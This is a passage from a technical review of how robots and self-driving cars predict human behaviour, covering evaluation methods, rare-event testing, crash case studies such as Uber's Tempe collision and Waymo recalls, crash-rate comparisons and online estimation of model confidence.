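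In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) isolated this effect in a small simulated world where a software agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. Twelve numbers describe the world, but only six of them, such as the position of the key, affect what the agent should do. The researchers added random errors to the predictions of these six numbers, the other six, or both. Two models whose total errors differed by only 1% reached the goal in 97% and 37% of attempts. Over 55 models, the rank correlation between total error and success was −0.25, where −1 would mean that a larger error always went with less success. For the error in the six relevant numbers, the correlation was −0.84.

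This world contains no people, and the researchers knew which numbers mattered because they had built it. They also tried to estimate which numbers mattered from a learned model, but it did not work. Designers of real robots have the same difficulty working out which numbers matter.

### A merge that depends on the other driver

In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) compared a planning-based predictor with a neural network in a simulated merge. A robot car drives in the middle of three lanes, and two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes. Another driver is behind the robot, in the middle or left lane. The robot can pull into the left lane in front of her if she makes room, or lose time waiting for her to pass. To choose well, it has to predict how she will respond to its movements.

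The other driver was a program that planned five time steps ahead. It weighed progress against getting close to the robot, nearing a lane edge, leaving the road, and accelerating or steering harshly. It also had access to the robot's plan. The planning-based predictor was built on exactly these assumptions and learned the weights by inverse reinforcement learning. The network, which the researchers call a black-box model, had three layers of 128 units and predicted the driver's actions from both cars' recent movements and the robot's plan. Both models were first trained on recordings of the driver alone on the road.

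With the planning-based predictor, the robot merged in front of the driver before the model had any data on how she responded to other cars. The model already included a penalty for being close to another car, so the planner could predict that she would slow down. The network had trained only on data from a driver with no other cars to respond to, so it predicted almost no response, and the robot waited for her to pass.

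Whether more data helped the network depended on how the robot collected it. Recordings of the robot driving past at a constant speed did not help, probably because the driver never had to respond strongly. The researchers then repeatedly let the robot drive using the network's predictions and retrained the network on the results. This also failed, because the network did not predict that the driver would yield. The robot therefore never pulled in front of her, and the new data contained no examples of her yielding.

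The network improved only when the researchers added recordings of a robot that already knew how the driver would respond and merged accordingly. Swamy and colleagues write that it then matched the planning-based predictor's performance with about ten times as much data, but that on average the robot still let the driver pass first. A real robot cannot collect such recordings before it has a good model, but recordings of people merging among other people might work instead. A method that learned the robot's actions by trial and error, without any human model, needed several orders of magnitude more data and still did much worse.

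### Drivers who broke the model's assumptions

The first comparison favoured the planning-based predictor, because the simulated driver behaved exactly as that predictor assumed. The researchers therefore changed the driver in eight ways. One version could not see cars in her blind spots, and another planned only a single step ahead. A third swerved as soon as the robot angled towards her lane. The most hostile version tried to stay in front of the robot.

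The planning-based predictor still gave better results than the network at first with all the changed drivers. With enough data, the network matched it in most cases but never did better. This is surprising, since a flexible network should have an advantage when the planning-based predictor's assumptions are wrong.

Swamy and colleagues traced part of the reason to the robot's planner, which looked only a few steps ahead. Merging early in front of the hostile driver earned more reward than waiting over the whole drive, but it was a poor choice over those few steps. The planning-based predictor overestimated how much she would slow down, which made the merge look worthwhile and so offset the planner's short-sightedness. An accurate prediction would have made the same planner wait. However, the reward does not measure safety, and few people would want a real car to merge because its model overestimated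 how hard an aggressive driver would brake.

In another test, models trained on the original driver were used to predict the changed drivers without retraining. The planning-based predictor generally transferred better than the network. Some changes made the driver slower, which made it easier to merge in front of her, and the robot earned more reward than with the original driver. The network predicted these slower drivers badly because their movements were unlike its training data. With the driver who swerved early, both models performed about as well as before.

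Swamy and colleagues warn against generalising from these results, because they come from one task with invented drivers. In another task, wrong predictions might lead a short-sighted planner to a bad plan. In an earlier version of the study, the robot approached the driver from behind to make her move over, and most wrong predictions still led to the correct plan. The researchers expect black-box models to outperform planning-based ones on average if they have enough data of the right kind. The network's failure to learn from its own driving may be the more lasting result, because a larger network would have the same problem if the robot never tried the manoeuvre.

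### The planner's share of the result

How well larger networks perform also depends on the planner that uses their predictions. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) tested several predictors in 50 simulated driving scenes where the robot car and another road user were due to reach the same point at nearly the same time. One planner used only the most likely path of each road user. The other, a contingency planner, prepared separate plans for several possible paths and put off choosing between them. The driving score runs from 0 to 1.

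| Predictor | Collisions, single-path planner | Score | Collisions, contingency planner | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictions | 12% | 0.75 | 2% | 0.88 |
| MTR, 65 million parameters | 12% | 0.70 | 8% | 0.82 |
| MTR, 9 million parameters | 16% | 0.70 | 2% | 0.85 |
| Simple motion rules | 18% | 0.70 | 4% | 0.75 |

Even with perfect predictions, the single-path planner had more collisions than the contingency planner had with any of the imperfect predictions. It also scored no higher with MTR than with simple rules such as constant velocity. The contingency planner benefited from the networks, but it did at least as well with the smaller MTR as with the larger one.

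Each collision changes these rates by two percentage points, so the ranking of the two networks could be due to chance. The other road users also followed their recorded paths regardless of what the robot did. This test is too small to refute Waymo's finding that driving improved as its networks grew.

A predictor's consistency over time can matter as much as its accuracy. Predictions from AutoBot, a third network, often jumped from one likely path to another between time steps. The single-path planner therefore kept changing its plan, and its score fell to 0.59. ADE does not measure these jumps, because it scores each prediction separately.

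### Robots among real people

In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026), 80 people worked beside a robot. Two people at a time built towers from blocks in a square 3.5 metres wide while the robot drove between the tables. The experiment ran in Michigan with a slim 25-kilogram robot and in Toulouse with a bulky 227-kilogram one.

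The robot used the same planner throughout but treated people in five different ways. It ignored them, assumed they would stand still, assumed they would move at constant velocity, or used one of two more complex models. One is CoHAN, a hand-built model that plans paths for the people and the robot together and assumes that both help avoid a collision. The other is the Human Scene Transformer, a network that the researchers had trained on pedestrians in a street.

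The constant-velocity model had the lowest ADE at both sites, 1.15 metres in Michigan and 0.93 in Toulouse. But people, and the team as a whole, completed slightly fewer tasks per second when the error was lower, and there was no significant link between error and discomfort or perceived workload. People changed speed less abruptly with the transformer than with constant velocity, although the transformer's ADE was higher. Team output was higher with the robot that ignored people than with either complex model, but people found that robot less comfortable than the one with the transformer.

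Stratton and colleagues point out that predictions with the same ADE can be wrong in different ways. For example, if a model underestimates someone's speed, the robot may try to pass in front of them and block their way.

CoHAN's main assumption also failed. At both sites, the robot did more than the people to avoid collisions, and in Michigan people on average moved towards a conflict with it. CoHAN's ADE was 1.51 metres in Michigan and 0.95 metres in Toulouse. The small robot may have been easier to ignore, although the sites differed in other ways too. The robot moved at no more than 0.3 metres per second, so the study provides little evidence about injuries from faster machines. The researchers also had not adapted the transformer to such a small space.

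A robot can also move better when its predictions are more accurate. In another real-robot test, reported in *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2025), a network had an average displacement error of 0.53, compared with 0.64 for a constant-velocity model. With the network, the robot's safety margins were 41% to 75% larger and it reached its goals 21% to 47% faster, though it was somewhat less efficient in dense crowds.

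### Regret and the predictions that did harm

After a robot has been in use, its designers may have thousands of wrong predictions and need to find the harmful ones. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, do this with regret, which compares the robot's action with the best one it could have taken in hindsight:

$$\text{Regret} = \max_{a} R(a, h) - R(\hat{a}, h)$$

Here $h$ is what the people actually did, $\hat{a}$ is what the robot did, and $R$ is the robot's reward. Suppose the factory robot loses 1 point for waiting and 100 for hitting someone. When it hits the first worker, its regret is 99. Its regret over the second worker is zero, because crossing was the right choice whatever he did.

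Rewards are hard to compare between scenes, so the researchers also define a version of regret that uses probabilities. They apply the Boltzmann rule to the robot's own options, given what the people did, and subtract the probability of the chosen action from that of the best one. In one of their driving examples, the robot expected a stopped truck to move and had a collision. In another, it swerved sharply at a junction. The ordinary regrets were nearly equal, at 11.4 for the collision and 11.7 for the swerve. The probabilistic regrets were 0.56 and 0.34, which correctly ranked the collision as the worse decision.

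In one trial of the measure, a small wheeled robot mispredicted a person's path but still reached its goal, with a regret of 0.05. In another, its misprediction led to a collision, and the regret was 0.31.

In a larger test, Nakamura and colleagues ran 96 simulated driving scenes of 20 seconds each. The 20 scenes with the highest regret and the 20 with the highest ADE overlapped by only 35%. In one scene with a high ADE, the network repeatedly predicted that a distant car would change lanes, but this did not affect the robot's behaviour.

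They then set 20 scenes aside for testing and retrained the network on different selections from the other 76. One selection contained the 20 scenes with the highest regret, which they give as 23% of the data. The table shows the results on held-out scenes with high regret:

| Retraining data | ADE | Collision cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 10.8 |
| 20 random scenes | 0.37 | 7.2 |
| 20 scenes with the highest regret | 0.33 | 3.8 |
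| All 76 scenes | 0.33 | 1.2 |

Retraining on high-regret scenes gave a prediction error comparable to retraining on all the data, but its collision cost was about three times as high. The comparison is rough because the prediction errors (ADEs) come from the best of three training runs, the collision costs are averages over all three, and only three held-out scenes had high regret. The results support choosing high-regret scenes when a team can use only some of its data, but they do not show that the remaining scenes are unnecessary.

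Regret also depends on a sensible reward and accurate recordings. The calculation keeps people's movements fixed, though they might have moved differently if the robot had chosen another action.

### Driving patterns behind the average

Researchers can also check whether a model reproduces particular things people do, which an average error doesn't show. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022) did this in *Beyond RMSE*, using recordings from two US highways, US 101 and the more congested I-80. RMSE, the root mean square error, measures distance error and gives extra weight to large misses.

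The comparison covered CSP-LSTM, a neural network; IPBT, which uses networks to combine candidate paths; and BIP-KM, a planning-based predictor. Their prediction errors five seconds ahead were 4.5, 5.6 and 6.2 metres respectively. All three predicted almost perfectly which car would pass first when one joined the highway. This may require little modelling of how cars interact, since the car due to arrive first usually passes first, and BIP-KM did this while predicting each car separately.

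Courtesy lane changes were harder to predict. On US 101, drivers were more likely to move over when a joining car was due at the merging point within a second of them. This difference was statistically significant five seconds before the merge, and none of the models reproduced it. CSP-LSTM had the lowest RMSE but predicted the fewest lane changes near the ramps on both highways. A robot car using it might brake on the ramp because the model predicts that no one will make room.

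The models also left smaller gaps than people did. Predicted cars came within 0.3 metres of another vehicle more often than real cars did, though in under 1% of cases. For lane changes away from the ramps, CSP-LSTM and BIP-KM followed the human pattern fairly well on US 101, but all three models mostly failed to match it on I-80.

The evidence on courtesy is limited because the significant difference appeared on only one highway and at one of five time intervals. Srinivasan and colleagues also scored only each model's most likely path. A model that gave a lane change a 40% probability would count as missing it, even though a contingency planner could use that prediction.

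### How complete a model has to be

No model reproduces everything people do, so designers have to decide which omissions are acceptable. Markkula and Dogar argue that the choice depends on the robot's purpose. They distinguish what a person can do from the narrower range of what she would prefer to do. A home robot that misjudges her preferences may annoy her, but a self-driving car that requires her to react faster than she can may injure her.

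For tasks that people already do together, one suggestion is to ask how much some part of a person's behaviour could be simplified before the outcome changed. A robot car that only follows another car may need little more than realistic ranges for that car's speed and braking. One that merges probably also needs to predict whether drivers will signal, respond to its signals and make room. Researchers can test such guesses by removing one ability at a time from a model and seeing how the interaction changes.

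By this standard, a model that misses courtesy lane changes is seriously flawed for a car that joins highways, but the flaw may not matter for a delivery robot on a pavement. Markkula and Dogar add that researchers cannot tell from a learned model which parts of human behaviour matter to the task. Until researchers identify those parts, they cannot know whether the model is good enough, even if its average error is low.

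### Simulated people can change the winner

The result of a closed-loop test can also depend on the model that moves the simulated people. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested driving planners in two kinds of simulated traffic. In one, the other cars followed the rule-based intelligent driver model. In the other, a neural network moved the cars closest to the interaction, and the rest followed recordings. On difficult scenes with rule-based traffic, the hand-built planner PDM-Closed scored 75 out of 100 and the learned Diffusion-Planner scored 69. With the network's traffic, PDM-Closed scored 67 and Diffusion-Planner scored 76.

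The rule-based cars react only to the vehicle ahead, and Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues warn in *When Planners Meet Reality* (2025) that such passive traffic can hide a planner's faults. The network's traffic matched recorded driving more closely, but it was generated by the same kind of network that Diffusion-Planner uses, which may have helped that planner. Which planner does better can also depend on the scenes chosen. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), which used eight kinds of simulated driver, a planner trained by trial and error beat PDM on interactive scenes, while PDM did better on randomly chosen ones.

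### What an evaluator should ask for

An evaluator should ask for closed-loop results with the planner that the robot will use. The same planner should also be run with perfect predictions and with constant-velocity predictions. If the robot still has collisions when the predictions are perfect, a better human model will not prevent them. If constant-velocity predictions work as well as the learned or hand-built model's, that model may not be worth the added complexity.

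The developers should report collisions, near misses and delays separately, because a combined score can mislead. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* reports that, across eight driving systems, closed-loop performance correlated at 0.83 with the open-loop score for progress but at only 0.45 with the score for avoiding collisions. The closed-loop benchmark penalised slow driving, so a cautious system could rank low.

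The simulated people should respond to the robot, and some of them should break the human model's assumptions, as the hostile driver did. The evaluator should also check whether the training data include people's responses to the manoeuvres the robot will attempt. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of motion prediction, suggest also including realistic sensing errors and measuring computing time and how steady successive predictions are. Low-speed tests with real people can then show whether they cooperate as much as the model assumes.

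Finally, the evaluator should ask for the recordings with the highest regret and those with the largest prediction errors, as well as the number of scenes used to calculate each collision rate.

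## Estimating how often people do something the model misses

A short calculation shows that a robot that has met 100 people without a failure may still fail in up to 3% of its encounters. Designers can therefore seldom measure rare behaviour by waiting for it. Instead, they can make it more common in simulation and study accidents involving robots already in use.

### How much a clean record proves

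Let $p$ be the share of encounters in which the robot fails. If the encounters are independent, so that a failure in one does not change the chance of a failure in another, the chance of getting through $n$ of them without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The designers look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

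When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost equal to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ encounters without a failure, the designers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$ (the rule of three), because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 encounters without a failure. A factory robot that meets 200 people a day would need 1,500 days, or about four years. A fleet of 1,000 such robots would have 200,000 encounters a day and could finish in a day and a half. But if the rate is 1 in 100,000, the same fleet would average two failures a day. If one failure in a thousand injures someone, there would be an injury about every 500 days.

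A robot that meets the target can easily fail the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 200,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 encounters without a failure. A single failure raises the 95% upper limit from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so the designers would then need about 470,000 encounters in total.

The rule also assumes that the test resembles later use. If the 300,000 encounters involve the same 50 workers in the same hall, they contain much less variety than one would expect from their number. Changing the shelves or the software weakens the evidence further, because the old record then comes from a different hall or robot.

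Collision counts alone don't show how well the model predicts people, because a robot can mispredict a person and still miss her by luck. Designers can instead check how often people end up outside the region that holds 99.9% of the probability in each prediction. This should happen in about 1 in 1,000 encounters. If it happens in 1 in 50, the model is missing something in roughly 2% of encounters. This check needs only a few thousand encounters and no accidents, but it reveals little about behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 encounters.

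### The curse of rarity

More driving produces more recordings of rare behaviour, but slowly. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that this rarity is harder to overcome because a traffic scene has many variables, such as the weather, the road layout and what each road user does. With ten values for each variable, three variables give 1,000 combinations and ten give 10 billion. Neural networks reduce this problem by finding simpler patterns in the data, but they need informative examples to do so, and in driving the examples that matter most for safety are extremely rare. A hundred recordings of children running into the road may include none at night in the rain.

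During training, the algorithm estimates how to change the network's parameters by averaging a correction over many examples. Liu and Feng consider a case in which only a small share ρ of the examples contains useful information about safety. The corrections from all the other examples average out to zero over a very large dataset, but in any one batch they leave random noise. The researchers compare the variance of this estimate with the variance it would have if the algorithm set the ordinary corrections to zero:

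$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{all}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\text{rare only}}$$

If one example in a million is informative, the variance is at least a million times as large, and the typical error a thousand times as large. Rare events also have little weight in the training loss, which adds to the problem. The result assumes that ordinary and informative examples produce corrections of similar size. Liu and Feng expect similar sizes mainly at the start of training, so the increase in variance may be smaller later.

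One remedy is to train only on the informative examples, which someone must first identify. The network has to learn from crashes and also from near misses in which the car did the right thing. Even in a recording of a crash, most of the seconds beforehand may be ordinary driving.

Predictions of rare behaviour are also hard to check. Suppose drivers do something dangerous in one case in a million, and a model puts the probability at one in 100,000. The error is only nine in a million, too small to affect an average score, but the model overestimates the danger tenfold and may make the robot too cautious. A model that puts the probability at one in 100 million underestimates the danger a hundredfold, and its average score is just as good.

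Liu and Feng use a human rate of about one death per 100 million miles as the benchmark for testing whole cars. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower.

### Making rare events common in simulation

Simulation is cheaper than driving, but ordinary simulation also needs an enormous number of runs. To estimate a small probability $p$ with a relative error of ε takes about $1/(p\varepsilon^2)$ runs, which for a probability of 1 in 100,000 and an error of 10% is 10 million. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, reduced the number with importance sampling. The simulated people behave dangerously more often than real people do, and the calculation then corrects for the difference:

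$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p_0(x_i)}{p_\theta(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \le \gamma]$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $N$ simulated scenes. Its probability is $p_0$ in normal conditions and $p_\theta$ in the altered simulation. The function $f$ measures safety, for instance as the shortest time to a collision. The last term is 1 if $f(x_i)$ is at or below the danger threshold $\gamma$ and 0 otherwise.

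Suppose workers in the factory hall run in 1 of 10,000 encounters, and the robot hits a tenth of those who run and nobody else. The collision rate is then 1 in 100,000. The designers make the simulated workers run half the time, so each collision gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 1,000 simulations, about 500 workers run and the robot hits 50 of them. The estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the true rate. Ordinary simulation would need about five million runs to produce 50 collisions.

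Designers seldom know beforehand which behaviour is dangerous. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore used a search called the cross-entropy method. The software runs a batch of simulations, picks out the most dangerous ones, makes similar scenes more likely, and repeats. They used it to test a learned driving system on a simulated highway, among cars controlled by neural networks trained to imitate recorded drivers. The search varied these networks' parameters and the cars' starting positions and speeds. It produced between 2 and 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulation. The gain is much smaller than in the factory example, probably because no single variable on a highway separates dangerous from normal driving. But the search also ranks the dangerous scenes by how likely they are in normal traffic, which helps engineers decide what to fix first.

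This method is circular because the normal probabilities $p_0$ come from a human model. If real workers run in 1 of 1,000 encounters and the model assumes 1 in 10,000, the estimated collision rate is ten times too low, and more simulations only make the wrong figure more precise. If workers sometimes crawl under a conveyor belt and the model leaves this out, it will never appear in a simulation. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the result is meaningful only as far as the behaviour of other drivers can be estimated, and that their recordings do not show how people respond to self-driving cars. Their simulated road represents I-80, where Srinivasan and colleagues found that three models mostly failed to reproduce how people change lanes.

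Designers can repeat the estimate with several models of human behaviour and report the range. They can also check whether simulated people brake hard or change lanes as often as recorded people do. Neither check will reveal behaviour that nobody has recorded or imagined, though designers sometimes learn of such behaviour from an accident.

### Missing goals and lost tracks in Tempe

Uber's fatal crash in 2018 is the best-documented case. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the software put each object into a class and gave most classes a typical goal. It predicted, for example, that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, although the software could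 predict a crossing from their measured speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

Uber's automated driving system never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate how she was moving.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
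| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or other, alternating | Stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane, fully in its path |

The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision. Within the software's braking limits, a car at that speed can stop in about 42 metres, so a correct prediction then would have left enough room to stop. The prediction failed mainly because of two hand-written assumptions, the missing goal and the rule that discarded her track. Both mattered because of a fault in perception, which kept changing how it classified her. With an unbroken track, even a constant velocity model would probably have predicted that she would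 cross in front of the car.

Other parts of the system failed too. Once the software recognised the emergency, it delayed braking for a second, because Uber wanted to avoid sudden stops for false alarms, and then began only a gradual slowdown. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The NTSB said the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed.

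### A hidden bus front and a backwards pickup

In March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of a San Francisco bus at about 10 miles per hour. Nobody was hurt. The bus had two sections connected by a flexible joint, and as it pulled out in front of the car, its rear section hid the front one. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered 300 units, the software predicted that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would move with it. But the bus was slowing down. Cruise explains in *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* that the car braked too late because it responded to the predicted movement of the front instead of the actual movement of the rear.

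The assumption that the rear of a bus follows its front is correct, and it looks hand-written. The mistake was letting it outweigh what the sensors measured. Cruise did not disclose whether a neural network predicted the front section's movement, so learned prediction may also have played a part.

Cruise's cars had driven more than a million driverless miles, and the company found no other collision with this cause. But it had introduced the faulty code only ten weeks before the crash, so miles driven with earlier software were no evidence that the new code was safe.

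In December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards along a centre turn lane in Phoenix, with the pickup sticking out at an angle into the next lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit it too. Neither collision injured anyone. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), which covered 444 vehicles, attributes the collisions to an incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) traces the error to the persistent mismatch between the directions the two trucks faced.

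This was a prediction failure, but Waymo entered "not reported" in the field for its cause, and outsiders cannot tell which kind of model failed. Designers often write equations in which a vehicle moves in the direction it faces. A network could learn the same pattern, because nearly every vehicle in its recordings moves that way. As in Tempe, assuming the vehicle would keep moving as measured might have worked better.

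The second collision also shows that the rule of three can mislead when failures are not independent. Both cars ran the same software and met the same truck. How often this error causes a crash depends mostly on how often someone tows a vehicle this way.

### Failures outside the human model

Some serious failures don't involve a prediction. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise recalled 950 units the following month. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) concerned the subsystem that detected collisions and controlled what the car did after an impact.

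School buses have been a more persistent problem for Waymo. In December 2025, the company recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because they could slow down or stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drive past it. In one case in Austin, a car drove past a bus while a student was crossing. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports 23 violations in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January 2026. The Austin district said the violations had continued after the recall. In November 2026, the road safety regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars.

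NHTSA has yet to determine the cause. Because the cars often stopped at first, the fault may lie in how the software decides when to start moving again rather than in its model of the children. Waymo's safety chief said its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week. If the number is 3,000, a week without a violation would show only that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, which still allows up to three violations a week. It would therefore take many weeks without a violation to show that a repair had worked.

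### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car without passengers hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account that draws on video, reports that the SUV was in a queue at a stop sign and that she had got out of the car behind it and crossed quickly between the two vehicles.

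Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the company's car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her. A model that predicts the paths of visible people would have had no earlier track of her to use, so the collision is not clearly a prediction failure. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. A model of human behaviour could include people who may be out of sight, and a planner could slow down for them.

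Waymo compared its car with a computer model of a fully attentive human driver, who would have hit the girl at about 14 miles per hour. An impact at 6 miles per hour has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14. But the comparison appears to start the modelled driver in the same place and at the same speed as the car, so it tests how quickly a driver reacts, not whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly.

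By a rough estimate that leaves out reaction time and the girl's own movement, a slightly slower car, travelling at 15 miles per hour, would have stopped before reaching her. Braking at a constant rate over a fixed distance lowers the square of the speed by a fixed amount, here $17^2 - 6^2 = 253$, which is more than $15^2 = 225$. The collision happened about 12 metres beyond the end of a 15-mile-per-hour zone, in a stretch where the limit was 25.

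In June 2026, Waymo introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a newer model of a careful, competent driver, to judge how well its cars avoid crashes. ReD uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep surprise low. According to Engadget's *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*, the modelled driver revises its beliefs as a situation develops and allows for uncertainty about what others intend. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) report in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* that the model closely reproduces combined results from earlier research. It also matches when drivers respond and which manoeuvres they choose in two driving-simulator studies.

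That is good support for using the model to judge reactions in similar situations. However, four of the seven researchers work for Waymo, and the model is meant for judging Waymo's cars. Drivers in a simulator may also be more alert than drivers on a familiar street. As with the simulated traffic in rare-event testing, the reliability of the comparison depends on how accurately the model represents people.

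### Crash rates

These cases come from fleets that have driven many miles. Their crash reports are hard to compare with those of human drivers, because US companies had to report even scratches, whereas human drivers leave many real crashes unreported. To make the comparison in *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted 159 such crashes, 64 of which involved driverless Waymo cars.

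Those cars had driven about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Their crash rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, with motorways left out for both. In the table, a ratio below 1 means that Waymo had the lower rate:

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
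| Running into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The overall advantage is clear, but the intervals for pedestrians and cyclists both include 1, so the data do not establish a difference for either group. The data also do not establish whether Waymo has a lower rate of fatal crashes than the human drivers. Waymo had none in those 50 million miles, but the rule of three puts the upper limit on its rate at one per 17 million miles, which is higher than the human drivers' rate of about one per 45 million.

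Crash rates are also an indirect measure of the human model. The Waymo car was standing still in 28 of the 64 crashes. The researchers judged it the main contributor in only five and were uncertain about another five.

Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their judgements of the reports were subjective. They add that about half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, which lowers the number of injuries, and that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. A car can therefore beat that average and still do worse than a careful driver. The results also varied by city. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars crashed 76% less often per mile than human drivers did. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the two rates were about equal, though the Austin result is based on very few miles.

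Waymo has since published figures for 270 million miles driven up to the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. It also reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists. This much larger sample is better evidence on people outside cars, although the company did the analysis itself. The fleet's record includes a death. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and was then hit by another car.

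Outsiders cannot calculate such rates for the other companies. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), they must report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage.

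## Detecting that a person is not behaving as predicted

A robot can check its model of a person while it is operating by comparing each prediction with what the person does next. One surprising step is weak evidence that the model is wrong, but if the robot waits for several, the person may reach it first. The methods below differ mainly in how quickly they can detect a failure and how often they raise false alarms.

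### Estimating confidence from a person's steps

Fisac and colleagues had the robot continually estimate the model confidence β rather than fixing it in advance. Researchers usually call β the rationality coefficient, because a high value describes someone who nearly always takes the best action. Fisac and colleagues instead treat it as a measure of how well the model currently fits the person. If someone walks around a spill that is missing from the robot's map, β should fall even though the person is behaving sensibly.

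The software keeps a list of about ten possible values of β and a probability $b(\beta)$ for each. When it observes a step $u$ from position $x$ by someone whose goal is $g$, it applies Bayes' rule:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta) = \frac{P(u \mid x, g; \beta)\, b(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'} P(u \mid x, g; \beta')\, b(\beta')}$$

The Boltzmann rule gives the probability of the step. The software makes a prediction for each β and averages the predictions, using $b(\beta)$ as the weights. As low values of β become more probable, the averaged prediction spreads out and the planner has to leave more room.

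The software can also estimate the goal and β together by keeping a probability for every pair. If a person turns from one listed goal to another, the software can then attribute the new direction to the new goal, without a lasting loss of confidence in the model. Fisac and colleagues suggest that a falling β could also signal when the robot should re-estimate other parts of its model.

### The walk to the drinks machine, continued

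In the earlier example, someone set off at −45° towards a drinks machine that was not on the list of goals. With β fixed at 10, the model assigned almost all the probability to the goal at 0°. Suppose the software now keeps that goal fixed but allows β to be either 0 or 10, each with a starting probability of 50%.

At β = 0, all eight headings are equally likely, so her step has a probability of 0.125. At β = 10, its probability is 0.048. Each step at −45° therefore multiplies the odds in favour of β = 0 by about 2.6. The table assumes half-second steps at 1.4 metres per second:

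| Steps at −45° | Time | Distance walked | Belief in β = 0 | Predicted chance that her next step is at 0° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 0 m | 50% | 51% |
| 1 | 0.5 s | 0.7 m | 72% | 34% |
| 3 | 1.5 s | 2.1 m | 95% | 17% |
| 5 | 2.5 s | 3.5 m | 99% | 13% |

After three steps, she is 1.6 metres from where she would have been on the way to the goal at 0°.

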